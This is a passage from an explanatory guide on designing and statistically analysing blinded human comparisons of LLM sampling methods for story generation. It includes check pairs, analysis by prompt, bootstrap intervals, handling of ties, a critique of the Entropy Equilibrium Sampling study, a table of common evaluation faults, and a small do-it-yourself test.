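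None of their eight benchmarks involved stories, and a collection of story requests may contain several tasks. If bedtime stories need a low temperature and surreal horror needs a high one, any fixed temperature is a compromise. A sampler that adapts could then do better in a fair comparison. That would help someone who never changes the settings, but perhaps not someone who already sets the temperature by genre. To check whether it helps the second person too, the testers could register a second baseline with the temperature tuned separately for each genre.

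### Generating the stories

The testers keep everything except the sampler the same, including the model file, numerical precision, system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) and length limit. They also record whether the software applies temperature before or after truncation. If the new sampler uses more computation, they give the baseline an equal amount, as in the comparison of Entropix with majority voting.

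Both samplers should run on the same machine. Kaplan ran one model on two computers with greedy decoding, and the outputs diverged after a few hundred tokens because the machines added numbers in different orders. Miller warns against lowering the temperature to make results less noisy, since that changes the behaviour under study.

For each prompt, the software generates five stories with each method, using seeds listed in advance. That makes 3,440 stories. The testers keep them all, including any that are blank, break off or turn into gibberish, because users would get those failures too. They allow a second attempt only after a fault unrelated to the sampler, such as a power cut, and they log each case.

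Some extra pairs can check the study itself. Kaplan's design suggests three kinds:

- **Old against old.** Both stories come from temperature sampling at the same setting, so each should win half the time. Kaplan's version of this check gave a difference of −0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08.
- **New sampler switched off.** Many samplers have a setting that does nothing, such as min-p at 0. Stories made with it should do no better or worse than ordinary ones. A similar check exposed two programming errors in Kaplan's software that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.
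- **A known failure.** One story comes from temperature 2 without truncation. Readers who don't reject the resulting gibberish aren't reading carefully.

With 100 pairs, the old-against-old check has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it would reveal swapped labels or a badly biased procedure, but not a small bias.

### Collecting the verdicts

In each comparison, a reader sees the request and one story from each method. The software hides which method wrote each story and randomizes their order, because the earlier experiments showed that labels and position can affect judgments. The reader chooses a story or says that neither is better. If 86 readers judge 20 pairs each, with no reader seeing the same request twice, they produce the 1,720 verdicts.

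The testers don't look at the results until they have collected all the verdicts. Checking after each fifth of the data, and stopping as soon as the difference is significant, raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

### Analysing by prompt

A win for the new sampler scores 1, a loss 0 and a tie one half. The testers average the five scores for each prompt, then average the 344 prompt averages. Suppose the final average is 53.0%. Treating the 1,720 verdicts as independent gives a 95% interval of 50.7% to 55.4%, which suggests a small improvement. A design effect of 2.2 widens the interval to 49.5% to 56.5%, which includes 50%, the score for no improvement.

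The actual correlation may not be 0.3, but the testers can get an interval without assuming a value. A computer draws 344 prompts at random, with replacement, from the 344 in the study, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all five verdicts for each prompt it draws and calculates the win rate. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the win rates form the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which adapts Kaplan's method, also resamples whole questions. It cites Messing, who found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

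Each reader gives 20 verdicts, so verdicts from the same reader may also be correlated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, uses generalised linear mixed models, which can handle several sources of correlation at once. These models separate the variation in scores into parts and estimate how difficult each test item is. Such a model could account for both prompts and readers.

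A choice between two stories for the same request is already a paired comparison. If readers score each story separately instead, the testers should subtract one score from the other within each prompt before averaging. As when two models take the same test, this cancels much of the variation between prompts:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If both methods' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance, and so halves the number of prompts required. (Miller's worked example gives the saving as a third, but the formula in the same paper gives a half. By that formula, detecting a three-point difference in the example takes about 730 questions, not 969.)

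Pairing works best with several outputs per prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the smallest significant difference between typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The difference is 11 points without pairing or averaging over each problem's outputs, 8 with either one, and between 2 and 4 with both. On most tests, Wang found that variation among answers to the same question added more noise than the choice of questions. It is unknown whether this also holds for people's opinions of stories.

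### Ties and inconclusive results

How ties are counted affects the win rate. Suppose readers see no difference in 900 of 1,000 pairs and split the rest 60 to 40. Dropping the ties gives a win rate of 60%, while counting each as half a win gives 51%. Both figures are correct, but the 60% describes only the 100 pairs on which readers had a preference. Lee drops ties, and explains that this gives the most optimistic estimate of the number of judgements a study needs. The 51% is more informative for someone deciding whether to switch samplers, but testers should report the number of ties either way.

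If the whole interval lies above 50%, readers prefer the new sampler on average. An interval that includes 50% doesn't show that the methods are equal. To show that, the testers need to choose a range they would treat as equal, such as 45% to 55%, and get a 90% interval that lies entirely within it. Kaplan used this procedure with a limit of 0.3 points. With 1,720 comparisons and two equal samplers, the test would succeed about three times in four. If neither test succeeds, the testers should report the result as undecided.

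A developer who tests six samplers has 15 pairs to compare and needs to correct for making that many comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows how to combine such a correction with pairing by question. The free software library *evalci* (2026) applies a correction across every pair of models, including those the user might prefer to omit.

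Finally, the testers publish the prompts, all 3,440 stories, every setting they tried, the code and the individual verdicts. The critics of min-p could recalculate the results of its human study only because the data were public.

### A real study with 50 comparisons

Published human studies of samplers are often much smaller. *Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free Sampling* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Entropy Equilibrium Sampling (EES), which has no setting of its own to tune. EES adds tokens from most to least probable and stops when their combined probability exceeds their normalised entropy, a measure of how evenly that probability is spread. In the soup example, it keeps "hot" and "cold" and narrowly excludes "good".

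Llama 3.1 8B continued the openings of Wikipedia articles at temperature 1, and people compared EES with six other samplers, using 50 pairs of texts for each. An LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did the same. These are the results against top-p, with p-values from a test that ignores ties:

| Judge and rating | EES better | Equal | Top-p better | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, quality | 11 | 29 | 10 | 1.00 |
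| People, diversity | 11 | 15 | 24 | 0.04 |
| LLM judge, quality | 17 | 9 | 24 | 0.35 |
| LLM judge, diversity | 8 | 14 | 28 | 0.001 |

Cai and colleagues write that EES won more quality comparisons than it lost against every baseline. Against top-p, it won 11 of the 50 pairs and lost 10, and people had no preference in the rest. EES therefore won 52% of the 21 pairs where people had a preference, but the exact 95% interval runs from 30% to 74%, so either sampler could be clearly better.

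The study had little chance of settling the matter. With 21 preferences, a significant result needs a split of at least 16 to 5. If people with a preference really chose EES 60% of the time, EES would reach that split only about one time in ten. Detecting that preference with 80% power would take about 460 pairs, because 58% of the pairs were ties.

The 50 pairs rule out a large advantage across all texts. Counting each tie as half a win, EES scored 51%, with an interval of roughly 42% to 60%. People usually saw no difference in quality, but the interval is too wide to show that the samplers are equally good.

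The evidence on diversity is stronger, and it goes against EES. Human raters scored EES lower, with a p-value of 0.04 that wouldn't be significant after correcting for all the comparisons in the study. But the LLM judge also scored EES lower, and on an automatic measure of repeated phrases, top-p scored 57 and EES 35 (higher means less repetition). The raters judged how creative and distinctive single texts were, so none of these results measure how much one text differs from the next.

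Cai and colleagues left temperature sampling out of the human study on the grounds that few people use it in practice, so the study lacks the most relevant comparison for someone who does use it. They did give the other samplers several settings each, chosen on separate texts, which is better than the setup in many papers. Their main argument for EES is that it holds up across temperatures without tuning, but you can't test that with 50 pairs at one temperature.

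### Common faults and their remedies

Leech and colleagues name many of the faults that this design is meant to prevent. They give examples of each but don't estimate how common it is. Many of these faults can happen by accident.

| Fault | Their name for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing with a weak or outdated method | Baseline hacking | Name the strongest existing method in advance |
| Tuning the baseline's sampler settings less | Runtime nerfing | Try equally many settings for both |
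| Choosing settings after seeing the test results | Runtime hacking | Tune on separate prompts, then freeze the settings |
| Adding a part that has no effect | Superfluous cog | Include a control without that part |
| Keeping only the prompts where the method wins | Subset hacking | Draw prompts at random and publish the list |
| Running many seeds and keeping the best | Golden seed | List the seeds first and keep every output |
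| Reporting one run without error bars | Point scores | Generate several outputs and analyse by prompt |
| Running many tests without correction | p-hacking | Register one main test and correct the others |
| Leaving settings out of the report | Runtime hiding | Publish the settings, code and order of operations |
| Not publishing a failed test | File drawer | Register the study and report whatever happens |

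### The objection that it costs too much

If a reader needs five minutes for each pair of 500-word stories, the full study takes about 143 hours of reading. At $15 an hour, that comes to roughly $2,150, plus the cost of the check pairs. A company can easily afford this, but a hobbyist with a free sampler probably can't.

The amount of work depends mostly on how small a difference the testers want to detect. An improvement as obvious as announcements often suggest takes little work to demonstrate. Detecting a true win rate of 70%, for example, takes 47 comparisons on separate prompts, or about four hours of reading. Testers who can't do enough comparisons to detect a 55% win rate can still run the smaller test and state how large a difference it could have detected.

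When an LLM judge replaces most of the readers, a small sample of human verdicts can correct its totals. Saaro, von Däniken and colleagues (2026) show how in *Do NOT Classify and Count*. They asked Llama 2 7B for 10,000 short stories, each with a specified mood. In a sample of 100, people found that 80% had the right mood. Three automatic classifiers put the figure for the whole set at about 64%, 72% and 74%. Saaro and colleagues used the human sample to estimate each classifier's error rates and correct its total. The error rates differed between story generators, so each generator needed its own human sample.

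The same correction is less powerful for a close contest between samplers. Suppose an LLM judge picks the new sampler's story in 75% of the pairs where people prefer it, and in 35% of the pairs where people prefer the old one. If people are evenly divided, this judge will report a 55% win rate for the new sampler. A hundred human verdicts could reveal that bias, but the judge agrees with people too weakly to add much. Even an unlimited number of its verdicts would add only as much information as 19 more human ones. If the two rates were 95% and 5%, the 100 human verdicts combined with the judge's would give as much information as about 525 human verdicts alone. Testers therefore have to measure how well the judge agrees with readers about these stories to know whether it can save money.

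### The objection that experts see more

An editor who has read hundreds of a model's stories may notice that the new sampler keeps ending them with the same twist. A reader who compares two stories at a time won't notice this. The comparison can test the editor's observation if the editor states it beforehand. Readers could then compare sets of five stories written for the same request, or count how many stories end with the twist.

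An expert who is sure they see a difference but can't describe it can take the same guessing test used to check blinding. With 20 unlabelled pairs, someone guessing at random would get 15 or more right only 2% of the time. Passing shows that the samplers differ in a way the expert can perceive, but not that the difference is an improvement. An expert who fails may still be right that there is a subtler difference, but has less reason to be confident.

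The hypothesis can come from a tinkerer's best example instead of a formal study, as long as the test uses new prompts.

### A version for one afternoon

One person can run a useful small test in about four hours:

1. Take 50 story requests at random from a public collection, and another five for tuning.
2. Spend half an hour trying three settings of each sampler on the five tuning requests, and pick one for each.
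3. Have a script write one story of about 250 words per sampler for each of the 50 requests, with fixed seeds.
4. Have the script shuffle each pair and save the key in a file that stays closed.
5. Read every pair and choose one story, even when the choice is close.
6. Open the key, count the wins and post all 100 stories with the result.

If the samplers are equal, one of them will win 33 or more of the 50 comparisons only about 3% of the time, so a result of 33 to 17 is reasonable evidence of a difference. A test that requires at least 33 wins has a 78% chance of detecting a sampler that truly wins 70% of the time. That chance falls to 24% if the true rate is 60%, and to 8% if it is 55%, so a score of 28 to 22 is very weak evidence for or against a difference.

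Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula for error bars makes them too small when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. They provide free software with better methods. The threshold of 33 doesn't rely on that formula, because it comes from exact binomial probabilities.

The result describes one reader's taste, which is enough for someone choosing a sampler for personal use. To learn whether other readers share the preference, the tester could send the same shuffled pairs to ten friends. This would add 500 verdicts, but the test would still cover only 50 requests, with one story from each sampler per request.
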